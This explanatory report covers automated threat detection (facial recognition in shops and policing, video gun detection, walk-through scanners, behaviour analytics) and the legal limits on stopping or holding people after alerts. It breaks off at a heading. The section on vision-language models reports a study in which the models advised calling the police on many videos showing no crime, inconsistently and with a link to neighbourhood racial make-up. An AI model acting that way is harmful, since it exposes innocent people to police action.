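# Automated threat detection that stops, locks out or holds people

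## How an automated threat judgment comes to stop a person

Automated threat detection uses cameras, scanners and software to judge whether a person is a threat or carries one. Some systems look for an object, usually a gun or a knife. Others look for particular people by comparing each passing face or number plate with a watchlist, a stored set of faces or plates that the operator wants to find. The sensors and software together make up the detector. Based on the detector's output, a guard may ask a shopper to leave, a door may stay locked, or a police officer may make an arrest. Each of these is a restriction, meaning anything that limits where a person can go.

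Facial recognition comes in two forms. Live facial recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass a camera. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for a face taken from footage of a past event.

### Who uses these systems

At least 13 police forces in England and Wales have used live facial recognition, and every force there uses the retrospective form, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Police mainly want it for its speed. The government estimates that finding a suspect takes two weeks or more on average by traditional methods, but a few hours or even minutes with facial recognition. In London, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

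Results vary considerably from place to place. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures, and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported one false match and no arrests that came directly from the cameras.

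Police also use facial recognition at concerts and football matches. When they parked a facial recognition van outside one concert venue, nobody reported a stolen phone, although police would normally expect around 220 thefts. The van may well have kept thieves away, but a single concert is weak evidence.

Shops use facial recognition to reduce theft and assaults on staff. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), the supermarket chain Sainsbury's reported 46% less theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour in its trial stores, and said that 92% of offenders did not return. The trial covered only two stores, and the announcement gives no comparison with similar stores without the cameras. The supplier, the British company Facewatch, serves more than 125 retailers and sends over 50,000 alerts a month, according to Salivio (2026) in *Facewatch launches crime platform with police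 alerts*. Tesco has chosen retrospective facial recognition, which is not live, for over 3,000 stores, according to *Daily Mail – Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), on the press page of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

Schools hope to spot a gun or an unwelcome visitor early. Government Technology reported, for instance, that St. Mary's High School in St. Louis got face recognition cameras from Blue Line Technology, a company founded by three current and former police officers.

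### From the shop door to the exit

Suppose a woman called Ruth goes into a supermarket that subscribes to Facewatch. A camera at the entrance photographs her face, as it does everyone's. Software on a remote server converts the picture into a template, a set of measurements of the face, and compares it with the templates of people whom shops have reported for crimes. For each comparison, the software calculates a score for how alike the two faces are.

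The operator has set a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. If Ruth's face scores below it against every face on the watchlist, the software deletes her template and she buys her milk. Apart from a sign at the door, she has no reason to know that anything happened. A threshold means little outside its own product, because different algorithms score on different scales. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a typical threshold of 0.64 and a minimum of 0.6. Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* gives 99% similarity, with an exception for faces that one of the company's analysts considers a match anyway. These figures don't show that the shops are stricter than the police.

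Suppose Ruth looks a lot like a woman who stole spirits from the shop in the spring, and her score clears the threshold. A second algorithm repeats the comparison and a person verifies the result before the shop receives an alert reporting a possible match. The alert, which Facewatch calls "a recommendation", includes the pictures, a percentage, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence.

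A member of staff compares the pictures with Ruth, who is standing by the fridges. This is the human check, a person's review of an alert before anyone imposes a restriction. British police call it adjudication (College of Policing, *Terminology*, 2022). If he sees that Ruth is not the person in the pictures, he clicks "no match" and the alert disappears. If he thinks the match is right, he follows the shop's own procedure, which Facewatch says can range from doing nothing to intervening. In this case, he imposes a restriction by telling Ruth to leave.

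The last stage is release. Ruth is free to go when she reaches the pavement, but her release is only half complete, because the system will score her face just as high tomorrow. To fix that, she needs an appeal, a procedure in which someone reviews the judgment and corrects the record. If a door had locked on her, someone would also have needed an override, a control that immediately cancels an alert or releases a lock, gate or robot.

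Police follow much the same steps from a van, with officers in place of shop staff. A gun detector has no watchlist, and its score reflects how closely an object resembles a weapon. A retrospective search differs most from Ruth's case, because the person is no longer near the camera when the search is run. British police software returns a list of the most similar custody photographs, a trained operator decides whether any of them matches, and an investigating officer makes further checks before anyone looks for the suspect.

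### Doors and gates that act by themselves

The man by the fridges could have looked at Ruth and dismissed the alert. In some systems nobody has that choice, because the detector controls the lock.

In 2019 the Jacksons chain tested a door that used facial recognition to screen customers at a convenience store in Tacoma, Washington. *When convenience meets surveillance* (2019) describes a camera under the awning that photographed each customer and software that compared the picture with a database of known robbers and shoplifters at that location. The door would not unlock for a customer in a mask. Jacksons planned to run the system from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.

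According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Blue Line Technology introduces First Line Facial Recognition*, Blue Line's product sorts every face as known, unknown or alert and opens the door only for a face that is known and cleared, so it shuts out strangers as well as suspected robbers. A MotoMart shop in the St. Louis area used it less strictly, opening the door at night for anyone whose face the camera could see clearly and keeping it locked for anyone in a mask or hood. In Audacy's *Fenton company says its technology is helping stores shut the door*, Blue Line's chief executive claims that police calls among its clients fell 95% over five years. This is the company's own figure, and the drop could have other causes.

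British airports use the same principle in reverse, so a low score stops a person. An eGate compares a traveller's live photograph with the image in the passport chip and opens if they match. Britain had 293 of these gates at 21 ports of entry in 2023, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*. Most travellers pass straight through. The rest go to an officer, who may not be able to explain in detail what went wrong, as the government warns in *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*. Automated checks can also keep a door locked when no threat is involved. One Oxfordshire fuel shop has a "beer cave" that opens when software estimates that the customer is over 25, according to ID Tech Wire's *UK Fuel Shop Deploys Facial Scanning to Control Alcohol Sales Access* (2025).

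The practical difference for operators is when a person first reviews the case. If the detector alerts a guard, the guard checks before anyone is restricted, but if it controls the lock, the restriction comes first and the check waits until someone arrives. An eGate has an officer nearby, while a shop at three in the morning may have one cashier behind a counter, or no one who knows how to open the door.

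### The ladder of restrictions

What an alert leads to can be mild or very serious. The possible responses form a rough ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Watched. Staff or officers keep an eye on the person, who may never find out. Strictly this restricts nobody. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police recorded ten people whom its cameras had falsely flagged, and officers did not stop four of them.
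2. Approached. Officers spoke to the other six, each for under five minutes.
3. Refused entry, or told to leave. This is what usually happens in shops. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a man whom staff wrongly accused of shoplifting and ordered out of a Home Bargains when he had come in for vitamins. Afterwards he was scared to go into a shop.
4. Held, by staff, by police or by a locked door. In February 2024 officers in London kept a man named Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents, according to the local news site South East Londoner.
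5. Arrested, or subjected to force. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating a computer's candidate matches as sufficient grounds, as McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, recounts.

One alert can lead to several increasingly severe measures against a person within minutes. Get Licensed's *Facial Recognition Is Live in UK Shops*, advice from a firm that trains security guards, treats approaching, refusing entry and detaining as steps the same guard might take after one alert. Official counts of wrongful arrests would leave out Thompson's half-hour stop, because the officers threatened to arrest him but did not.

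### Right and wrong alerts

An alert is a true positive if the person really is the one on the watchlist or has a weapon, and a false positive if not. A real threat that raises no alert is a miss. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose between the two kinds of mistake, because raising it gives fewer false positives but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

The College of Policing illustrates the terms with a detector that picks out nine of every ten listed people and raises one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass. If 1,000 people go by and ten of them are on the watchlist, the result looks like this:

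| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 (true positives) | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 1 (false positive) | 989 (correctly ignored) | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people passing the detector who really are what it looks for, here ten in 1,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here nine in ten. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the software. If the crowd included one listed person instead of ten, about half the alerts would be wrong.

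The numbers above are illustrative. The National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition algorithm that the Metropolitan and South Wales police use, at the forces' settings. The algorithm found 89% of listed people and, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, wrongly flagged at worst one passer-by in 6,000.

Published error rates are easy to misread because they can be shares of different totals. The Metropolitan Police gives its false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. South East Londoner puts the rate for 2025 at 0.56%, down from 87.5% in 2020, and percentages of that size only make sense as shares of alerts. Both the 0.0003% and 0.56% figures can be right, though the second is nearly two thousand times the first. The share of alerts is the one that matters to someone an officer has just stopped. Facewatch claims 99.98% "operational accuracy" for its matches. If that is a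 share of alerts, 50,000 alerts a month would include about ten wrong ones.

Misses are harder to count because a listed person who walks past unnoticed leaves no record. Testers measure them with a seeded test, in which they send known volunteers or objects past the detector among the ordinary traffic. British police can put their own officers and staff on a "Blue Watchlist" for these tests.

A correct match does not by itself justify restricting someone. Police watchlists include people who are not currently wanted for arrest, such as registered sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders after alerts and found three in breach of their conditions. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, Big Brother Watch complained that most of the people the force flagged over the whole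 year were not wanted for arrest. The police would answer that checking on such people is part of the purpose.

### Four errors that look alike

Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London made a customer named Warren Rajah leave the shop. The Independent attributed the mistake to the technology in its headline, *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*, but explained in the article that staff had confused him with another man. A customer in that position cannot tell whether the technology or the staff made the mistake. Anyone trying to prevent another case has at least four separate faults to consider, and fixing one may not fix the others.

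The detector can be wrong. In Thompson's case, the software matched his face to a watchlist entry for someone else. A higher threshold or a better camera might help prevent such errors.

A watchlist entry can be wrong even when the system matches the face correctly. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that staff at the discount chain B&M accused a customer, Byron Long, who had bought £7 worth of cat treats on his previous visit. His data was evidently in the system, since it later had to be removed. A higher match threshold would not help him, and a better detector would pick him out more reliably. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner asks for one correction when the entry is wrong and another when the system mistakes someone for a listed person. A shop that has listed the wrong person must remove that person's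 biometric data completely. After a false match there is no entry to remove, and the shop should instead consider adding a note to the listed person's record so that staff who see the next alert know about the lookalike.

Staff can approach the wrong person. Sainsbury's told the trade magazine Asian Trader that Facewatch had correctly detected an offender entering the store, but an employee approached Rajah instead. The companies have an interest in clearing the software, but part of their account could be checked, and Facewatch says its data protection team found that Rajah was not in its database. A second customer, Matt Arnold, got the same explanation after staff removed him from the Dulwich branch. Sainsbury's suspended the technology involved while it investigated, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. However,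 an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), attributes Arnold's misidentification to the system itself. The label "human error" is also imprecise. B&M and Facewatch used it for Long's case too, which seems to have begun with a bad entry rather than a guard looking at the wrong man. A figure like 99.98% may not reflect either kind of mistake, because it measures how well the software and its checkers match faces before an alert goes out.

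Finally, people can act on an alert that a human reviewer has correctly cancelled if they haven't been told. This happened in 2025, when police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland over a supposed gun that security staff had already ruled out.

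## Choosing what the system detects

The buyer of a system has to decide what it should look for before anyone discusses thresholds or locks. A walk-through scanner measures how metal disturbs a magnetic field, and a face recognition camera measures how alike two pictures are. No detector on sale measures danger itself, so people have to infer from the measurement that someone is a threat, and that inference is much less certain with some detectors than with others.

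### Faces

The software behind Ruth's supermarket camera first uses a neural network to find the faces in the picture. It then rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A second network turns the adjusted image into the template, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train this network on many photographs of the same people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Nobody decides what each number stands for, so an operator can't read, say, the width of a nose from a template.

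The last step is the comparison with the watchlist, and a common measure of likeness is cosine similarity. For two templates *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of how large the numbers are overall. Identical templates score 1, while templates of two unrelated people usually score close to 0.

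Every face added to the watchlist gives the software another chance to flag the wrong person. At its worst, the police algorithm wrongly flagged one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the list, which is about one error in 60 million comparisons. So an algorithm can be extremely good at telling two faces apart and still stop the wrong person on a busy street.

Lookalikes and close relatives cause the errors that are hardest to fix, because a template records appearance and these people look alike; even a better camera won't separate identical twins. Poor light, blur, a steep camera angle or a pulled-down cap mostly cause misses, because they lower the match score of the person the operator wants to find. Error rates can also differ between ethnic groups.

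Even a perfect match establishes only who someone is, not whether they are dangerous. A number-plate reader doesn't even establish who is driving, since it identifies only the car.

### Guns on camera

Video gun detection uses an object detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around guns. The detector draws its own boxes on frames from a camera and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A product may wait until the object appears in several frames in a row to avoid reacting to a single odd frame.

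Gun Detect, a widely used product from the Virginia company Omnilert, runs on a school's existing cameras. Omnilert's staff review alerts above the threshold before passing them to school security, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The company says more than 600 schools use it.

Guns are small, and security cameras usually cover a lot of ground. Suppose a camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide covers a 20-metre stretch of car park. Each metre gets 96 pixels, so a 20-centimetre pistol is about 19 pixels long. At that size, a phone or a folded umbrella can look much the same. Shadows can also hide a gun's outline, and glare can create a false one. At Kenwood High School, the system flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun.

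Difficult pictures reduce accuracy even without time pressure. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested software that British police use to identify seized knives by comparing a photograph with a catalogue. The score, based on how near the top of the results the right knife appeared, was 85.7% for moderately difficult photographs but 63.4% for hard ones, with unusual angles, extreme lighting or much of the knife hidden. Detection on a live camera is harder in one respect, because the system must first determine whether there is a weapon.

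Even a very low error rate can produce frequent false positives when a system examines a lot of footage. Baltimore County, whose schools include Kenwood, connected its system to more than 7,000 cameras. If the software examined one frame per second from each camera over a seven-hour school day, it would process about 176 million frames. At one error per 100 million frames, it would produce nearly two false positives a day.

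An AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026). Calculating the system's precision would also require the number of false positives.

The main limitation is that a camera can only detect a gun that is in view, so a pistol in a rucksack raises no alert. Omnilert says that spotting a visible firearm before the first shot gives schools more time. This is plausible when someone carries a rifle across a car park, but detection helps much less when someone draws a pistol in a corridor.

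### Walk-through scanners

Venues use walk-through scanners to find hidden weapons. Coils in the scanner's pillars produce a changing magnetic field, which passes through clothes and bodies almost undisturbed. The field creates small electric currents in metal, and those currents produce a weak magnetic field that the scanner detects. This signal depends on the metal object's size and shape and the type of metal.

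A traditional metal detector raises an alert when the signal is strong enough, so visitors have to empty their pockets. Newer scanners pass the signal to a classifier, software that has learned from examples to separate weapons from ordinary belongings, so in theory visitors can walk straight in with their phones and keys. The best-known of these scanners is Evolv Express, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv.

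Weapons are hard to tell apart from ordinary belongings by their metal. A laptop contains a lot of metal, and an umbrella has a long metal shaft. A knife may contain very little, so a setting that ignores keys may also ignore the knife. The digital rights group EFF quotes an official complaint that Express detects only metal objects and that calling it anything other than a metal detector is "solely a marketing distinction". This slightly understates what the classifier does, but neither Express nor an ordinary metal detector would detect a ceramic blade.

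The classifier may also add less than buyers expect. IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, turned down the sensitivity of conventional metal detectors and found that they performed much like Evolv's scanners. According to *How Metal Detectors Can Perform Like Evolv At 90% Lower Price*, the adjusted detectors still flagged laptops, water bottles and umbrellas, and often missed smaller weapons. IPVM did not have an Evolv scanner to test alongside them.

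A newer approach uses Wi-Fi. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, puts small sensors near school entrances to measure how people and their belongings change how radio waves bounce. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched its system off in November 2026 because it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the result was "not near" that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges". The school will get a refund and keep its older walk-through detector.

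### The record of Evolv's scanners

Evolv has the longest public record of these suppliers, and buyers can learn a lot from the gap between its early claims and its results. In 2021 its chief executive said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), an American centre, tested Express that year. Its public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3, and the scanner detected many types of gun every time. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, a private report gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between about 25% and 60%, but even 25% would be a serious problem for a venue worried about knives.

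Both scores could be right because 2.84 was a composite of 41 "functional areas", according to Evolv's own account of the test. One bad result hardly moves an average of that many areas, so a buyer should ask for the result for each type of weapon.

The BBC also reported that an Evolv employee had marked the conclusion about knives for deletion in a draft. NCS4 replied that it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv did not dispute the private findings. It said it told customers about the scanner's limitations, but that publishing them would show attackers how to get past it. This argument has some merit, but keeping the limitations private leaves the public unable to check what a venue has bought.

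In October 2022 a student took a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner into a school, and someone used it to stab another student. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv in November 2024. It said that school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing and the false alarm rate reached 50%, which presumably means that the scanner flagged about half of the people carrying nothing dangerous. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned that the setting would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which removes much of the reason for buying the scanner.

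The FTC accused Evolv of misleading customers by claiming, among other things, that its Express scanner detected all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the complaint alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. Ferguson added that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 test as fully independent without disclosing that the company had helped to design it.

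A court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or labour costs only if it has reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

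Evolv responded that the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The cancellation right covered about 237 of its 5,323 scanners, and Evolv paid no penalty, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). The charge was deception, and no court ruled on how well the scanner works. But the marketing was about what the scanner could detect, so it is hard to judge the marketing without also judging how well the scanner works.

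In the summer of 2024, police tried Evolv scanners at 20 New York subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives, or 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police found 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported. If each knife came from a separate alert, the scanners raised 130 alerts, and about one in eleven led to a knife.

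The scanners may have found no guns because nobody carried one through, so the result doesn't show that they would miss one. Riders could refuse the search, and police did not say how many did. Police also did not say how many officers the scanners needed or how long each search took, so outsiders can't compare the pilot with other uses of the same officers. Mayor Eric Adams had called the technology a "game-changer" when the pilot began. Evolv did not respond to ABC's inquiries.

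Other places had far more false positives. The campaign group S.T.O.P. and IPVM watched Evolv scanners at five New York attractions and a bowling alley. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* says the scanners falsely flagged one visitor in four, and up to 54% on rainy days, presumably because of umbrellas. It also says operators routinely ignored alarms or made only a cursory check. This makes the false-positive figure slightly less reliable, since without proper searches nobody could be certain that none of the flagged visitors had a weapon. For a venue, the ignored alarms are worse than the false positives, because a guard who waves everyone through will also let in anyone carrying a gun.

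Rates of 4%, 25% and 50% may be consistent with one another, because customers can adjust the sensitivity and students carry laptops that many subway riders don't. In Rockford, Illinois, the school district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops, according to NBC 5 Chicago. A buyer therefore needs figures from a similar building, at the sensitivity setting it plans to use.

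Evolv has kept growing despite this, gaining 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026 as its revenue rose 34% to $43.8 million. In June its bag scanner was designated a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology", as Express already had been, under a US law that limits a maker's liability after a terrorist attack, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Evolv's sales language is more careful than it was in 2021. In a 2026 brochure, the company offers to help venues "balance safety and a positive visitor experience" and warns that frequent alarms tire operators and can lead to missed threats.

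Evolv's page about third-party tests also lists testing by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025 and the National Safe Skies Alliance in 2024. Evolv restricts access to some of the reports, so buyers should ask to read them before signing a contract.

The scanners still catch some weapons. In November 2026 a student at McKinney High School in Texas faced charges after an Evolv system detected a firearm, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026). KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reported that some Utah schools also see the scanners as a deterrent. Deterrence is hard to measure, because a student who leaves a knife at home does not appear in any statistics. But the weapon detection system at Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan did not go off when a student brought in a loaded gun in October 2026, according to Escalante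 and White (2026), in *Kalamazoo Public Schools*.

### Behaviour

Some software detects behaviour instead of objects or faces. To detect loitering, it tracks each person from frame to frame, times how long they stay in a marked zone and sends an alert after, say, ten minutes. To detect aggression, it estimates the positions of people's joints and classifies their movements, or uses microphones to pick up shouting. To detect fare evasion, it checks for people climbing over a ticket barrier, crawling under it or following another passenger closely. Operators have tried such software in London and France.

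An accurate measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The system may correctly detect that a man has stood by a station entrance for ten minutes, but he may be waiting for his sister. Teenagers play-fighting or friends hugging can be mistaken for a fight, and a father with a pushchair who follows his daughter through the barrier can be mistaken for a fare evader even though he has his own ticket. Crowds add technical errors, because when one person walks in front of another, the software can swap their identities and then time the wrong person.

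Behaviour software is more useful when the behaviour it detects is itself the harm. A fight in progress or a person on the railway tracks needs attention whatever the people involved intended. Loitering matters only if it is a sign of something else, which it usually isn't.

### Language models that describe a scene

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It converts an image into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, then generates a written answer to a question about the image. An operator can therefore ask whether anyone is climbing the back fence without training a detector for fence climbing. The operator can also ask the model how to respond, but this is much riskier.

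Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested three models of that time on 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. Human annotators had classified what happened in each video and found a theft or break-in in 39.4% of them. The researchers gave each model up to ten still frames per video and asked separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They repeated each question three times.

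| Share of answers that were "yes" | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | about 12% |
| Call the police, all videos | 20% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Call the police, videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up about four in five of its responses to the police question. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police for nearly half of the videos. In one example, GPT-4 found no sign of a crime in a clip of a person waiting at a door, but recommended calling the police about possible mail theft when asked the police question.

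The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different answers on 30.4% of videos, Gemini and Claude on 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Claude on 76.8%. Some of these disagreements were between a yes or a no and a hedged answer such as "it depends", which Claude gave often. Still, a security company that changed its model could change which visitors had the police called on them. The racial make-up of the neighbourhood was also associated with some of the models' advice.

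There are fair objections to the test. The annotators watched the videos, while the models saw only still frames and could miss a theft that happened between them. Calling the police can also be sensible before a crime has happened. Jain and colleagues did not compare the models with human viewers, although they thought it unlikely that residents would call so often about harmless visits. All three models are now long out of date, so the percentages don't show how their successors would perform.

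Current models can process video with sound. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 public recordings from police body-worn cameras, 118 minutes in all, and gave each system a fixed list of 16 event types, such as handcuffing and Taser use. Three of the systems were built on models from 2026. The fourth, which the researchers assembled themselves from several components, did best on five of the six measures.

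That system scored 63.1 out of 100 for detecting events, on a measure that penalises missed events and wrongly reported ones. Of the events it reported, 13.6% had no support in the recording. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, so it could record an officer's words as a suspect's. All the systems did worse on long recordings and noisy audio. They took less than 39 seconds to process a minute of footage.

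Mustafa and Husain describe this as a pilot. News outlets had published most of the recordings, so severe incidents are over-represented. The task was to describe past events, not to advise anyone what to do next, so the results don't show whether current models give more consistent advice about calling the police, but they do show that the descriptions such advice relies on can still be wrong. A reviewer at a desk can replay the clip and delete an invented event, which a police officer already running towards someone can't do. A buyer who wants to use a language model live should repeat the two-question test on the exact version it will run, with footage from its own cameras.

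### What each detector could justify

The restrictions below are practical upper limits for an alert that a person has checked. Whether the law allows them is a separate matter.

| Detector | What people infer from it | How directly that bears on danger | Restriction it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | This is the person on the watchlist | Depends entirely on why the person is listed | An approach to confirm identity, then whatever the reason for listing justifies |
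| Gun detection on video | Someone is holding a gun | Very directly, if the object is real | Keeping people away from the area and sending police |
| Walk-through scanner | Someone is carrying a weapon | Directly for a gun, less so for a knife that may be a tool | A short stop at the entrance for a bag search |
| Behaviour analytics | Someone is fighting, trespassing or planning a crime | Directly for a fight, very weakly for loitering | Sending staff to look; for loitering, watching only |
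| Vision-language model | Whatever its description suggests | Varies with the question and the model | None on its own; a person should view the footage and decide |

How easily someone can check an alert also matters. A guard can open a flagged bag and find the laptop within a minute, so a scanner with many false positives may be tolerable if the queue doesn't get too long. A supposed gun on video is harder to check, because the obvious way is to send armed people towards whoever is holding it. With loitering, there may be nothing to find. If a man says he's waiting for his sister, the guard has to decide whether to believe him, because a search can't confirm it.

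## Deciding what an alert may lawfully trigger

Buying a detector gives the operator no new legal powers. If a guard stops someone after an alert, a court would ask what the guard knew and whether it was enough to justify the stop, just as it would if there had been no software. Separate rules, most of them recent, limit where and when anyone may use facial recognition.

### What police need before they hold someone

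In England and Wales, an officer may ask anyone questions, but the person can usually refuse to answer and walk away. Officers have no general power to hold someone just to find out who they are. To hold someone for a search, an officer normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying something such as a weapon or stolen goods. To arrest someone without a warrant, the officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect them of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary, for example to protect someone or to allow a prompt investigation. The officer must actually suspect the person, based on facts that would make a reasonable outsider suspect them too.

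Under American law, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which means specific facts that point to a crime rather than just a hunch. For an arrest, they need probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed an offence. The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage, so a supplier's precision figure alone can't determine whether an alert meets that standard.

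### What shop staff can do

In both countries, anyone who completely confines another person without legal authority commits false imprisonment, and the victim can sue. A guard who blocks the only exit has confined the customer, even if the door is unlocked and the confinement lasts only a few minutes. An honest mistake is not in itself a defence.

Turning someone away is different from holding them, because they can still go anywhere else. When the Jacksons door in Tacoma stayed shut, a masked customer was free to walk away. If a door locks behind a customer and there is no other way out, the shop needs a legal reason to keep them there.

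A shop can usually ask anyone to leave without proving anything, unless its reason is unlawfully discriminatory. Ruth therefore has little protection under detention law when staff send her out of the supermarket because of a bad match. Her remedies come mainly from data protection law, and include rights to an explanation and a correction.

Most American states give shops a limited power to detain people, known as the shopkeeper's privilege. Staff who have good reason to believe that a customer has stolen goods may hold them for a reasonable time, in a reasonable way, to investigate. An alert that a customer stole spirits in the spring gives no reason to think that she has a bottle in her bag today. Staff would need more evidence, such as seeing her hide a bottle and walk past the tills.

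England has no such privilege, so shop staff rely on the power of citizen's arrest in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Anyone may arrest a person whom they reasonably suspect of stealing at that moment. Once the suspected theft is over, the power applies only if somebody actually committed it. In either case, the guard must also have reasonable grounds to believe that an arrest is necessary, for example to stop the person getting away before the police arrive, and it must not be practicable to leave the arrest to an officer.

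In *R v Self* (1992), a store detective and a bystander tried to arrest a man who had left a shop with a bar of chocolate. A jury acquitted him of theft. The Court of Appeal held that, because there had been no theft, nobody had been entitled to arrest him, and it overturned his conviction for assault with intent to resist arrest.

That rule matters for watchlists. Byron Long had bought the cat treats that B&M staff apparently thought he had stolen. If a guard had arrested him for theft, the arrest would have been unlawful however accurate the match was, because no theft had taken place. A police officer with the same information might have been protected, because an officer needs only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

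### Whether an alert alone is enough

An alert from a well-run police system can look like ample grounds for suspicion. The judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) report in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that only 2.1% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts from January to 10 September 2024 were false. An informant who was that rarely wrong would be exceptionally reliable. None of the force's 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false, although with so few alerts the underlying error rate could still have been as high as about 0.7%.

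A person on a police watchlist may not be wanted for arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A correct match alone would have been a poor reason to arrest the other 79.

An officer must also take account of everything else he knows. The 98% is an average over all alerts, and it no longer applies once the officer sees that the man looks too young, or the man shows him a bank card in another name. Suspicion that was reasonable when the alert reached the officer's phone can stop being reasonable within a minute, and the officer then no longer has the power to hold the man.

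Alerts from other detectors are much weaker evidence. In the New York subway pilot, roughly one alert in eleven led to a knife, which is weak grounds for a compulsory search. Searches at entrances usually rely on consent instead, which is why riders could refuse and leave. A camera alert for a gun is stronger evidence once a person has confirmed a gun in the image. Even then, in American states where adults may carry guns openly, a gun on the street may not be enough to suspect a crime, though a gun in a school almost always would be.

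Under the Metropolitan Police's policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. They should first make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds. If someone won't cooperate, an officer who honestly believes it is necessary may act before checking, but must then check as soon as reasonably possible. This exception can't widen the officer's legal powers, so the officer still needs reasonable grounds as well as an honest belief.

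### Thompson and Carlo

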